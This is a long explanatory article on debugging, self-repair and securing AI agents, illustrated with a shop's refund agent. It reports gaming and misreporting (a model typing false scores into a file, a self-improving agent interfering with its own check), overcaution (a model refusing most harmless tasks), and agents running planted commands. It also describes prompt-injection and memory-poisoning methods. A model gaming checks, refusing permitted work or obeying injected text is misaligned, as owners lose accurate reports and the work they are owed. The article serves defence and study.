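Researchers tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's reports about its own thinking come from the J-space. When the model silently chose a sport, the pattern for "soccer" was active just before it answered. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. They then divided the representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical representation, yet swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally strong swap of the outside part did so in 5%.

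Most of what a model computes is hard for it to report, and some of that computation controls its behaviour. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, describes an experiment in which researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, Claude said French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. An engineer who relied on Claude's answer would have been wrong about what the model was doing, although nothing suggests that it was trying to deceive anyone.

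The research doesn't settle whether models can detect abnormal states. In their version of the injection test, the researchers began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the thought.

Reading the J-space directly may be more useful than asking the model about it. When Claude read faulty code, the word "ERROR" appeared in its J-space before anyone had mentioned a fault. When Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file of scores instead of improving the system as asked, "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. These are selected examples, and an engineer would need to know how often the same words appear in runs where nothing is wrong. The method also detects only concepts that fit in a single token. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. However, a company that rents its model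 can't apply the method without the provider's help.

### Using self-reports in debugging

A debugging system can use a self-report as evidence when something outside the model can confirm it. For the refund agent, that gives a different answer for each kind of statement:

| What the agent reports | How the shop could check it | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| "I opened one policy page." | Compare it with the recorded tool calls | Evidence once the record confirms it |
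| "I didn't check the page's date." | Look at the step where it opened the page | A strong lead, quick to confirm |
| "I followed every instruction." | Review the whole run against the current policy | Very little without that review |
| "I approved it because the limit is 60 days." | Replay the run with a different limit | A hint until the replay supports it |
| "I am 95% sure." | Compare earlier confidence ratings with results | A rough guide, if earlier ratings were accurate |
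| "Something about this request seems odd." | Examine the request and the documents | A reason to look, with no weight on the explanation |

Replay can let the shop test the agent's stated reason. The shop would restore the run to step 3, give the agent a page with a 30-day limit and let it continue several times, then do the same with the original page. If the agent refuses the refund only with the 30-day page, the limit affected its decision. If it pays in both cases, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

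Lindsey notes that earlier research found models can estimate their own knowledge to some extent but sometimes claim knowledge they lack. Checking an agent's confidence ratings takes many runs. The shop could collect all the refunds the agent rated 95% certain and see whether about 95% of them passed the nightly check. Even an agent whose ratings were accurate on average might have given the coat refund a high rating, since every document it had read supported the decision.

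The most useful self-report in this case would be the name of the document the agent took the return limit from, which the agent could give without any insight into its own workings. The harness could require this with every refund. An ordinary program could then confirm from the trajectory that the agent had opened that document, and check whether the document was still in force.

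## Making a fix last: changes to memory, instructions, code and model weights

Suppose the shop's agent opens the outdated page again, but a reminder from the harness directs it to the current policy, and the agent refuses the refund. The next customer's run starts with a fresh context, without the mistake or the correction, and the outdated page is still among the documents. To prevent another wrong refund, the shop has to change something that later runs will also use.

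Deleting the page would fix only that document. For wider protection, the shop would have to change the agent itself, and it could do that in five places:

| What changes | In the refund case | How the shop would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| A stored lesson | A note that policy pages can be out of date | Delete the note |
| An instruction | A line telling the agent to check the date of any policy | Restore the old text and retest other kinds of request |
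| A tool or workflow | A search tool that returns only policies in force | Restore the old version and anything that depends on it |
| The agent's own code | A policy check that the agent writes and adds to its harness | Find the responsible edit among all those the agent has made |
| The model's weights | Training on refund cases in which the agent checks dates | Return to the old model and lose everything else it learned |

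### Storing lessons from earlier runs

An agent's memory is whatever the harness saves from one run and supplies to another. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a memory of short written lessons, which works as follows:

1. When a new task arrives, the harness searches for the most similar earlier task. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
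2. It adds the lessons from that earlier task to the agent's instructions. At each step, the agent has to state whether it wants to use each lesson.
3. After the run, a language model reads the trajectory and judges whether the agent succeeded. It doesn't have the correct answer.
4. A model then writes several new lessons. A successful run provides strategies to repeat, and a failed run provides mistakes to avoid.
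5. The harness adds the new lessons to the store without merging or deleting any.

In one test, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase on a shopping site. Without memory, it looked only at the table of recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a lesson from an earlier run in memory, it opened the full order history and found the right date.

Across 684 web tasks, memory raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. It also raised the two Gemini models' success rates on software issues by 3 to 5 percentage points. Lessons from failures contributed to the improvement. On the 187 shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 46.5% of the time with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% when lessons from failures were added, a difference of only six tasks.

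The model that judged the runs was right only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90% and found little difference in the agent's success. One possible reason is that most lessons were general advice about using websites, which can be sound even if the judge mislabels the run that produced it.

A lesson that states a fact is more dangerous. If the judge marked the coat refund as a success, the model might store the lesson that the shop accepts returns for 60 days. Later runs would get the false limit from memory, so deleting the outdated page would no longer stop the wrong refunds.

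Adding more lessons can also make an agent worse. On the shopping tasks, the agent's success rate was 39.0% without memory and 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task. It fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with lessons from two, three and four earlier tasks. The agent completed ten fewer tasks with lessons from four earlier tasks than with lessons from one. Chance may explain part of that drop, but Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra lessons bring conflicts and noise. A shop with 10,000 requests a day would soon have far more lessons to choose from than this experiment did.

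### Rewriting instructions

The agent reads its instructions in every run, so a new instruction doesn't depend on the harness finding the right note. It also affects requests that have nothing to do with the original failure. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that rewrites instructions automatically and tests each new version:

1. The owner supplies example tasks and a way to score the results. The scorer can also return text, such as an error message or the requirements that an answer failed to meet. GEPA sets some tasks aside for validation.
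2. GEPA picks a version of the instructions and runs the system on a few of the other tasks.
3. A language model reads the instructions, the trajectories, the scores and the text feedback. It works out which instructions contributed to the failures and writes a new version.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same few tasks and discards it if the score doesn't improve.
5. If the score improves, GEPA tests the new version on all the validation tasks and adds it to the collection.
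6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average score on the validation tasks.

GEPA can build on a version that does best on particular validation tasks, even if another version has a better average. It is more likely to pick versions that lead on many tasks. If one version of the shop's instructions handled ordinary returns best and another was the only one to handle gift cards correctly, GEPA could build on either.

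Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes a model's weights. Across six tasks with the small open model Qwen3-8B, GEPA did 6% better on average and up to 20% better, using up to 35 times fewer runs. GRPO learns from a single score for each run, whereas in GEPA the model that rewrites the instructions can read what went wrong. The tasks included mathematics, answering questions from several documents and following formatting instructions, so the results are weaker evidence about agents that take 40 steps and change outside systems.

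GEPA also needs a reliable score. If the shop scored refunds against the outdated page, GEPA would make the agent better at applying the wrong limit.

Rewritten instructions can accumulate details from the cases that produced them. In the experiments, GEPA expanded a one-sentence prompt asking for a search query into several sections of advice, including an example about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. The example illustrates a useful rule about searching for the wider region when the first document covers only a small part of it. But the shop wouldn't want its refund instructions to fill up with details of old complaints.

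*AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) automates diagnosis and leaves the rewriting to people. Its fifteen checks look for faults such as contradictory instructions, examples that don't match the instructions, and outputs with missing fields. Most of the checks use a language model, which explains each problem and suggests three corrections. Two further tools look for the root cause of a failed run.

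The researchers applied the checks to CUGA, IBM's multi-agent system, on 24 tasks. The checks flagged problems at rates of 64–88%, but many of these were harmless because models often recover from small departures from a format. An automatic repairer that acted on every warning would therefore make many unnecessary changes. Mulian and colleagues instead decided what to change themselves. They corrected examples that contradicted the guidelines, for instance, and made names consistent across prompts. They then tested the new prompts on 204 tasks from a different benchmark:

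| Model | At least one success in three attempts, before | After | Average success per attempt, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 52% | 41% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 46% | 32% | 35% |
| Mistral Medium | 35% | 42% | 30% | 34% |

Gains also outnumbered losses on individual tasks. GPT-4o gained ten tasks and lost one, Llama gained twelve and lost four, and Mistral gained eight and lost two. The checks probably helped the researchers find real defects. But the experiment had no group of engineers who revised the prompts without the checks, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the checks and how much from the engineers' attention.

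### Repairing tools and workflows

A change to a tool can be more dependable than an instruction because the model can't ignore it. If the search tool removes expired policies from its results, the agent won't see the 60-day page. Developers can also test the tool by itself, without running a language model.

*SelfHeal* (2026) describes a benchmark of 37 bugs in agents, 19 of which are tool faults. The researchers collected the bugs from developers' posts and made sure they covered all four main components of an agent, so the proportion doesn't show how often tools fail in practice.

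Some companies build agents on platforms such as Dify, Coze and n8n, where the user connects ready-made nodes into a workflow. One node might search documents, another call a language model and a third send a payment. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* describes FlowFixer, which repairs these workflows in six steps:

1. It converts the failed run into a standard list of nodes, with their inputs, outputs and settings.
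2. A language model writes formal statements of what each node should have done. A statement might require that an output exists, that one node runs after another, or that a travel plan stays within the user's budget.
3. FlowFixer checks these statements against the run. It gives each node a suspicion score, which is higher for nodes that violate more statements and for nodes near the start, whose errors can spread further.
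4. It assigns one of sixteen root causes to the node it holds responsible, and each root cause has a matching repair strategy.
5. It proposes a patch that inserts, removes, replaces, appends or swaps nodes or settings.
6. It screens the patch for obvious problems, then runs the modified workflow on the original inputs. If the run fails, FlowFixer tries again with a new patch or a new diagnosis.

In one case, a question-answering assistant crashed when users sent badly formatted input. FlowFixer's first patch added a node to check the input but left the next node connected directly to the start, so the input would have bypassed the check. The screening step rejected this patch, and a second patch put the new node between the start and the next node. Overall, screening caught 84.6% of bad patches before FlowFixer ran them, and 99.7% of the patches it rejected were bad.

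FlowFixer repaired 71.3% of 443 workflow failures, compared with 58.8% for GEPA and 59.4% for the best competing method. It repaired 41.7% without its store of earlier repair attempts.

FlowFixer's weakness is that it accepts a repair as long as the modified workflow succeeds on the original inputs, much as GenProg accepted any patch that passed the available tests. A patch could pass by handling one customer's request and still fail on the next, or break requests that the old workflow handled correctly. For the refund workflow, FlowFixer would also need to generate a statement that the policy must be in force and have some way to check it.

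### Choosing which component to change

Each method above works on one kind of component, but the right repair may be to a different kind. DAAF, which Yuan and colleagues built for a telecom support agent, learns from experiments which of several prewritten changes is likely to help.

One difficulty is that the effect of a change can depend on other changes. DAAF therefore adds the available changes to the agent in random orders and measures what each one contributes:

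effect of c = average of [R(P with c) − R(P)],

where c is the change, P is the set of changes that came before it in a given order, and R is the agent's success rate with those changes.

Suppose the shop's policy pages have no dates. Telling the agent to check dates would not help by itself, and neither would adding dates that the agent never reads. A shop that tested the changes separately would discard both, even if together they prevented every wrong refund. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be added, each change has an effect of 0.5, because it prevents no wrong refunds when added first and all of them when added second.

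This happened often in the telecom experiments. Changes affected the outcome in 11.36% of tests when applied alone and 31.02% when combined with others. Testing each change alone found only 59 of the 515 pairs of task and change that had an effect in at least one test.

Gathering this evidence took 5,280 runs on 220 training tasks, for just five possible changes. Once trained, DAAF can choose a change for a new failure without running more experiments. It can also leave the agent as it is, or report that it has too little evidence to choose.

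A language model without this evidence did much worse than DAAF. A GPT-5.6 model read each failed run and a description of the possible changes, and its first choice was a valid repair 41% of the time, compared with 37% for random choice and 81% for DAAF. Its choices still rescued 36% of the failed tasks, compared with 12% for a plain rerun and 63% for DAAF.

The figures on harm are harder to interpret. Of the 31 tasks that had originally succeeded, an average of 6 failed with the language model's choices, compared with one for DAAF. But the overall success rate for plain reruns implies that about 8 of the 31 failed when nothing changed. The language model's edits may therefore have done no harm, and DAAF may have looked safer mainly because it left successful runs alone.

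Some failures needed more than one change. When Yuan and colleagues added a prewritten instruction to DAAF's first choice, the share of failures repaired rose from 63% to 82%. DAAF had estimated from the training runs that this would be the best second change. DAAF still couldn't recommend filtering out expired policies unless the shop's engineers had thought of it first.

### Letting an agent edit its own code

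An agent that edits its own harness can make changes that nobody prepared in advance. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that improves itself by trial and error. In each round, the system picks a version of the agent from an archive of earlier ones, analyses some of the tasks that version failed, and has it change its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works and can edit code, it joins the archive, and later rounds can build on it.

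Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks the agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The underlying model didn't change, so the gains came from changes to the harness, such as better tools for viewing and editing files.

This worked because programming tasks come with tests that can score each new version. But in one experiment, a version improved its score on a check for false claims by interfering with the check. If the shop allowed its agent to edit the harness, it would have to keep the nightly refund check, the payment limits and the records of each run outside the code the agent could change. Otherwise, the agent could reduce recorded failures without preventing any.

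### Changing the weights

Training is the only one of the five changes that alters the model itself. Reinforcement learning runs the model repeatedly and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agrawal and colleagues note that this typically takes tens of thousands of runs. The shop could train the model only if it ran an open one or its provider offered training.

Training can make a repair last. After Liao and Liang trained a small agent on successful repairs, it needed far fewer repairs. But their result concerns the situations that had called for repairs, and doesn't show what else changed in the agent's behaviour.

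The shop could keep a copy of the old weights and switch back if something went wrong. But unlike with written notes, it couldn't remove one bad lesson and keep the rest, because training spreads what the model learns across many weights. Training is therefore better suited to a general habit, such as checking whether a document is current, than to a fact such as the 30-day limit. A model that had learned the number might keep using it after the shop changed its policy.

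### How lasting changes go wrong

If a lasting change contains a mistake, the agent can repeat it in thousands of runs, even if no attacker has tampered with the change. Huo and colleagues also warn that an agent that learns from its own runs can drift from what its owner intended.

False lessons often start with a wrong judgement about a run. If an employee marks a correct refusal as a failure, the agent may store a lesson to be more generous. Other lessons are true but too specific. A note that one customer couldn't return a coat after 45 days won't help with boots after 40 days. A lesson can also be too broad. "Never refund a purchase after 30 days" would have stopped the coat refund, but it would also deny refunds to customers whose purchases fall under the older policy.

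Drift is harder to notice because each change can seem reasonable. Suppose the shop's agent learns from runs that customers rated highly. Customers like refunds, so refunds will be overrepresented in those runs, and the agent may gradually learn to offer ones that the policy doesn't allow. Shao and colleagues, who introduced the term "misevolution" in 2025 for harmful changes in self-improving agents, give excessive refunds caused by biased memory as one example.

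Small risks also add up when an agent changes often. If each change had a 3% chance of breaking something that nobody tests, and the chances were independent, 50 changes would have a 78% chance of causing at least one such break. The benchmark experiments described here can't show how large this risk is in practice, because none of them followed a self-changing agent through months of live work.

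### Testing, releasing and retiring changes

A change should pass tests that weren't used to design or choose it. Suppose the shop generates 20 new versions of its instructions and scores each on 50 requests. If every version has a true success rate of 80% and their results vary independently, the best will score about 90% by luck. The shop would see the true rate only when it tried the winner on new requests. GEPA's validation tasks reduce this problem but don't remove it, because GEPA also uses them to choose the winner. Agrawal and colleagues therefore measured the final result on a separate test set, and Yuan and colleagues also kept their training, development and test tasks separate.

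The shop also needs a version history that covers more than its code. DAAF assigns an identifier and a version number to every document, instruction and setting that it can change. ReasoningBank stores each lesson with the trajectory that produced it. With similar records, the shop could find every run in which the agent opened the outdated page and delete the lessons that came from those runs. Otherwise, someone would have to read every stored lesson and guess which ones depended on the page.

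Tests before release will miss some faults, so the shop should first try each change on a small share of requests. Suppose a new instruction raises the failure rate from 2% to 7%. Applying it to all 10,000 daily requests would cause 500 extra failures on the first day, compared with about 25 if the shop applied it to only 5% of them. That 5% would have about 35 failures instead of the usual 10, which is still a large enough rise to notice. This works only if the shop can detect the failures, so its nightly check would have to cover wrongly refused refunds as well as wrongly paid ones.

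Huo and colleagues recommend testing agents in a copy of the production environment, and deciding beforehand which actions need human approval and how to roll back a failure. AgentDevel, a system cited in the FlowFixer paper, treats each new version of a self-improving agent as a software release that has to pass set checks.

Lessons should also expire. Ouyang and colleagues suggest adding rules for forgetting or refreshing old lessons but leave this for later work, and their own system keeps everything. The shop could give each lesson a review date, or delete lessons about returns whenever the policy changes. Storing the location of the official policy instead of the 30-day limit itself would be safer still, because the agent's memory would not become outdated the next time the shop changes the limit.

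## Finding and fixing security weaknesses before attackers use them

Linking the agent's memory to the official policy keeps the memory from going out of date, but doesn't protect the agent from someone trying to deceive it. The old page that led to the coat refund was left there by accident, whereas an attacker would write a page, a message or a complaint specifically to make the agent pay.

Proactive threat mitigation means reducing that danger before anyone is harmed, and it has three parts. The shop can search its own agent for weaknesses, for example by attacking a test copy. It can limit the damage a successful attack could do, for example by capping refunds. And it can prepare to notice and contain an attack quickly.

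### Why an attacker is harder to stop than a fault

Unlike a fault, an attacker reacts to a repair. If the shop starts sending refund requests above $200 to an employee, a fraudster might well ask for $199 instead, whereas the outdated page won't start producing $199 refunds.

This makes tests less reliable as evidence that a repair works. Hundreds of successful runs show how the agent handles similar requests, but an attacker looks for requests that the shop didn't think to test. A low failure rate is also less reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying. If a defence stops 99.9% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then repeat whatever worked until the shop notices.

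### Prompt injection

A fraudster could hide a prompt injection in a return request, such as a note to the agent claiming that a manager has already approved the refund. The harness puts the note into the same context as the shop's instructions, and the model has to determine which text has authority. If it gets this wrong, the agent pays the refund. The nightly check would find that payment, but it wouldn't detect that the agent had sent another customer's address to a stranger.

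*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defences by where they act. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources, filter or mark untrusted text before the model reads it, or enforce limits outside the model that hold whatever the model decides. Training and filtering generally depend on learned behaviour, so they offer no firm guarantee. Attackers who adapt to the defence they face have beaten many published defences, including all eight in a study cited in *LogJack* (Shah, 2026).

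### Training an agent against an automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for weaknesses in the agent built into its Atlas web browser. The agent can click and type in the user's accounts, so a successful injection could send emails or money. The search works as a loop:

1. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker, rewarding it for injections that make the browser agent do harm.
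2. The attacker sends a candidate injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the browser agent would react, including its reasoning.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again several times before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent on the attacks that worked, with priority to those that current versions fail to resist.
5. Engineers use the records to improve monitoring, safety instructions and other safeguards around the model.

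The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one case, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and it sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users in December 2025.

OpenAI doesn't give the attack success rate before and after retraining, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, and it has far more computing power. But an outsider needs only one attack that the loop missed. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, which limits the damage if an attack succeeds.

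The shop could run a smaller version of this loop. A model could write hostile return requests for a test copy of the agent with a dummy payment tool. The shop could then tighten the agent's rules wherever it gave in, though it probably couldn't retrain a rented model.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The strongest evidence for automated security repair comes from ordinary software, such as the shop's payment program. A flaw in code has a location, and a developer can often demonstrate it with an input that crashes the program. After a repair, anyone can rerun that input to check whether the program still crashes.

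In the AI Cyber Challenge, run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, teams built systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The average patch took 45 minutes, and the average task cost about $152.

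The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 such flaws, 11 of which the systems patched. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later used the competition's records to count 25 flaws, 12 of them patched.

Before submitting a patch, a system typically compiled the changed program, reran the input that had triggered the flaw, and ran the project's own tests. The organisers checked the patches by hand after the competition. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that a patch had to be correct in substance, not just pass the tests without a crash.

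Zhang and colleagues showed how much the manual check matters by testing two general-purpose repair agents on the planted flaws. Experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent, although all had passed every automatic check. Some patches hid the symptom, for instance by capping a loop's repetitions without fixing the reason it never ended. Another stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along edges. GenProg's patches had the same kinds of problems years earlier.

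The two top-placed systems did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several inputs that trigger the flaw, ran the patched program on random inputs (fuzzing), or had a language model criticise the patch. Their patches were still wrong often enough that a project would want a person to review them.

No system patched seven of the Java flaws. Four were infinite loops, which make a program hang without producing the detailed crash report that most systems used to locate the cause. Several repair systems also broke down. One team's system stopped working after its main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and another team lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying fairly basic methods reliably could have finished in the top three.

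The finalists have since turned to software in everyday use. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. The report doesn't give the number that were fixed. Critical infrastructure operators have been slow to adopt the tools, and the third-placed team, Theori, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators.

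### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender applies similar methods to open-source projects. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reports that the agent contributed 72 security fixes in its first six months, some to projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. It uses a debugger and other analysis tools to trace each flaw's root cause. In one example, the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements in a file.

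CodeMender checks its patches with tests, fuzzing and a language model that compares the old code with the new. When the model finds a change in behaviour, the agent revises the patch. Google's researchers then reviewed every patch before submitting it, so the 72 fixes are the joint work of the agent and its reviewers. Popa and Flynn don't say how many patches the reviewers rejected.

CodeMender can also remove a whole class of weakness before anyone finds an example of it. Google used it to annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler inserts checks on memory access. In 2023, attackers exploited a memory overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones. Popa and Flynn say the checks would have made that flaw, and most others like it in the annotated parts, impossible to exploit.

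In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project, CodeMender tries to write a patch. According to Kilian and Ingram (2026) in *From Finding to Fixing*, the pipeline tests whether each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests. Google engineers review the patches during the trial period. The announcement gives no count of fixes, so the 72 from 2025 remain the best public measure of CodeMender's output.

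In all of this work, an agent repairs other software. That would help the shop if its payment program had a memory flaw, but an agent's weakness to prompt injection has no faulty line of code to replace. Rerunning one injection is also a weak test of a fix, because the attacker can reword it.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, assumes that a model may be deceived and restricts what the deception can change. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

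1. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.
2. Where the program needs information from untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as an order number.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
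4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labelled values against the owner's policies and allows or blocks the call.

CaMeL normally treats the user's request as trusted, but the shop can't trust its customers, so the trusted request would have to be the shop's own standing task of handling a return. The privileged model would write a program that looks up the order, reads the time limit from the official policy, compares the dates, and pays or refuses the refund. The quarantined model would find the order number in the customer's message. A planted instruction could make it give the wrong number, but couldn't add a payment to the program. A security policy requiring the order to belong to the customer would block a refund on someone else's purchase.

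CaMeL doesn't stop people from supplying false information. If the program took the delivery date from the customer's message, the customer could give a false date and receive a refund. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that untrusted data can still decide which branch of the program runs. The coat refund would also have gone through if the program had read the limit from the outdated page.

The protection reduces the number of tasks agents complete, because the privileged model has to write its program before it sees the text the program will process, so it can't adapt to an unusual message. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But in later tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks that teams of agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across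 five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

CaMeL ran in those tests without any policies on tool calls. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with its policies switched on completed only 18 of 48 tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks on it succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Both papers propose competing designs, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to its tests, so their results may understate what CaMeL can do. CaMeL also requires more computation. In tests with small models, *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without it.

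Some of the lost tasks require using untrusted text to determine where money or data goes, so no safe system should complete them unaided. *The LLMbda Calculus* cites a suggestion that the user confirm such steps. The shop could ask an employee to confirm them.

The benefit depends heavily on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on teams of agents using each of five models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended across agents |
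|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A few attacks got past CaMeL because it protects each agent separately. Text that one agent had treated as data could reach another agent as part of its instructions. The extended version prevents this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. This lowered the completion rate on the earlier set of tasks by another 3.2 percentage points.

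Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from GPT-5.5's perfect score without CaMeL that strong models no longer need such protection. The attacks were fixed in advance, and adaptive attackers have beaten every leading model included in large-scale tests. Models can also be too cautious. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised the benchmark as a security test.

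The shop could also check the program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with rules about the whole course of a task, such as

Always(refund paid ⇒ limit came from the official policy).

Software called a model checker examines the possible paths through the program. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model uses it to write a better program. This is self-repair with a dependable test, and it happens before any money moves. The checker can reject some safe programs because it considers ways of running a loop that would never occur. It also can't find mistakes that no rule covers.

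*Kairos* (2026) is less restrictive. It lets the agent work normally but holds some of its effects at the system's boundary. On one set of open-ended tasks, 1.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with a reported 37.8% for an undefended agent. The defended agent completed 51.7% of tasks when it was not under attack, close to the undefended agent's 53.3%, but only 37.1% under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. That trade-off would probably be worthwhile for the shop, since attacks should be rare and a delayed refund does less harm than a stolen one.

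### Responding to an attack under way

If an attack gets through, a company has to recognise it, contain it and work out which actions to reverse. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a 2026 survey, covers agents that take defensive actions with little or no human involvement once a threat appears. Researchers tested many of these agents in simulated environments, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform in a real company under attack.

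Giving such an agent a short list of permitted actions can make it safer. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security system that treats incoming monitoring data as untrusted and validates every action the model proposes. The shop's list might include pausing refunds, revoking one of the agent's passwords and sending all requests to employees. The shop can reverse each of these, but pausing refunds still harms honest customers, so an attacker who could trigger false alarms could disrupt the business.

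OpenAI also adds attacks it observes in use to its training loop, which may protect other users later. But a company can't respond to an attack it hasn't recognised. In July 2026, OpenAI didn't discover until a week after an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

### Attacks on the repair process

A debugging agent has to read records of failures, and much of the text in them comes from outsiders. Logs contain customers' messages, tickets contain their complaints, and trajectories contain the web pages and documents that an agent opened. The debugging agent may also have wider permissions than the agent it repairs, because it needs to change instructions, tools or code. An attacker who can't trick a refund agent into paying might do more damage by misleading the debugging agent.

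Shah tested this with eight models acting as debugging agents for cloud services. The logs and error reports they read contained planted commands, and the test software intercepted every command before it could run. When the agents had permission to fix problems, the share of trials in which they tried to run the planted command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8.8% of trials and GPT-4o in 52.5%. When Shah instructed the agents only to investigate and report, Llama still tried in 30.0% of trials, but no other model exceeded 1.9%.

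A model that resists the planted command can still attempt other dangerous ones, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 19.4% of trials. Llama attempted dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, so a company would have reason to restrict it even without an attacker. The agents in the test could propose any command, so these rates may be higher than at companies that allow fewer commands. Newer models may also do better.

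Of the 32 hostile texts, Microsoft's filter detected one and Google's none. Shah recommends giving debugging agents read-only tools where possible, requiring a person to confirm any change, and using ordinary software to block high-risk commands. These measures work even if the model believes the planted text. Cleaning the data can also help if the software uses the known structure of the logs. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which such cleaning blocked attacks on agents that manage computer systems, without hurting their normal performance.

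In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or harmful lesson into an agent's memory, where it affects later runs. The result can look like unintended drift, but the attacker chooses its direction. If the shop's repair process stored a customer's false claim of a 90-day return limit as a lesson, closing the complaint wouldn't remove the lesson. The shop would again have to trace the lesson, and every refund that relied on it, through its records.

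Some complaints report real faults, so the shop can't just ignore them all. It could apply CaMeL's separation to repair. A model without tools would read each complaint and return only the type of problem and the page concerned. Ordinary software would compare that page with the official policy, and the repair process would propose a change only if the two differed. For the false complaint about 90 days, the software would find that the page matched the policy, so the repair process would propose no change.

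### How far the fifth condition is met

The fifth condition for self-repair is that outsiders can't turn the repair process against its owner. A company can come close to meeting it by keeping the process narrow, with a fixed list of repairs, and having software outside the model check each repair against a source that outsiders can't edit. The shop's comparison of policy pages would qualify if neither customers nor the agent could change the official policy.

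No current method reliably protects a general debugging agent that reads whatever the logs contain and can run any command. Training makes such an agent harder to deceive, but nobody can show that it will resist the next attack. Restricting its actions gives stronger protection but also prevents some useful repairs, especially for unforeseen faults. Until that changes, a general debugging agent should propose repairs, and a person should decide whether to apply them.

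## What deployed repair systems do today and what they may change

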